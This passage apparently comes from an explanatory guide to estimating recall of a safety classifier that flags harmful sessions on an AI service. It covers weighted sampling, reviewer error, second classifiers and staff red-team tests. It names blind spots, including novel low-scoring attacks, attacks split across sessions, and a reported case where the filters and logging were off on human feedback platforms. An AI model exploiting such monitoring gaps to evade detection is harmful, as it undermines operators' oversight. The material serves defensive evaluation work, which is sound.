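| Needs more context | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Precision is therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how many of the 28 unresolved sessions were dangerous. The detector may have caught nearly all the dangerous sessions or only a tenth of them, and finding out requires reviewing sessions it didn't flag.

The simplest method is to review a random sample of the unflagged sessions. Suppose that in the earlier example of a service with one million sessions, the classifier flags about 10,090 and reviewers confirm that 90 of those are harmful. They also read 10,000 random unflagged sessions and find nothing harmful. At 95% confidence, there could still be up to about 300 harmful sessions among the 990,000 unflagged ones, so recall could be as low as 23%.

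To show that recall is at least 80%, the reviewers would have to read about 120,000 unflagged sessions without finding anything harmful. At five minutes each, this would take about 10,000 hours. If the classifier had missed ten attacks, a sample that large would probably contain at least one, so the reviewers would need to read even more.

Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily where they expect to find misses, such as among sessions that scored just below the threshold. Each harmful session they find then stands for a number of similar sessions that they didn't read:

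estimated misses = sum of 1 / (chance of being sampled), over the harmful sessions found

estimated recall = confirmed flags / (confirmed flags + estimated misses)

Suppose they read one in ten of the 10,000 sessions just below the threshold and find one harmful session, which counts as ten misses. They also read 10,000 of the other 980,000 and find none. Estimated recall is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. One harmful session in the second group would have counted as 98 misses and reduced the estimate to 45%, so they should report an interval with the estimate.

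The low-scoring sessions still need checking, because an attack unlike anything in the training data may get a very low score. A second classifier that works differently can help reviewers find some of these attacks. Random sampling should continue too, since both classifiers may miss the same attacks.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary test. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless sessions harmful, they will mislabel about ten of the 10,000 low-scoring sessions. Those ten would count as 980 misses and reduce the estimated recall from 90% to about 8%. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss. Even careful reviewers can overlook an attack split across several sessions, because they see only one piece of it.

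Operators can also have staff run known attacks through the live service and count how many the classifier flags. This measures recall only for attacks that the staff can think of, but it can reveal traffic that the classifier never reads. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. A staff member who ran a known attack there would have found no record of a flag.
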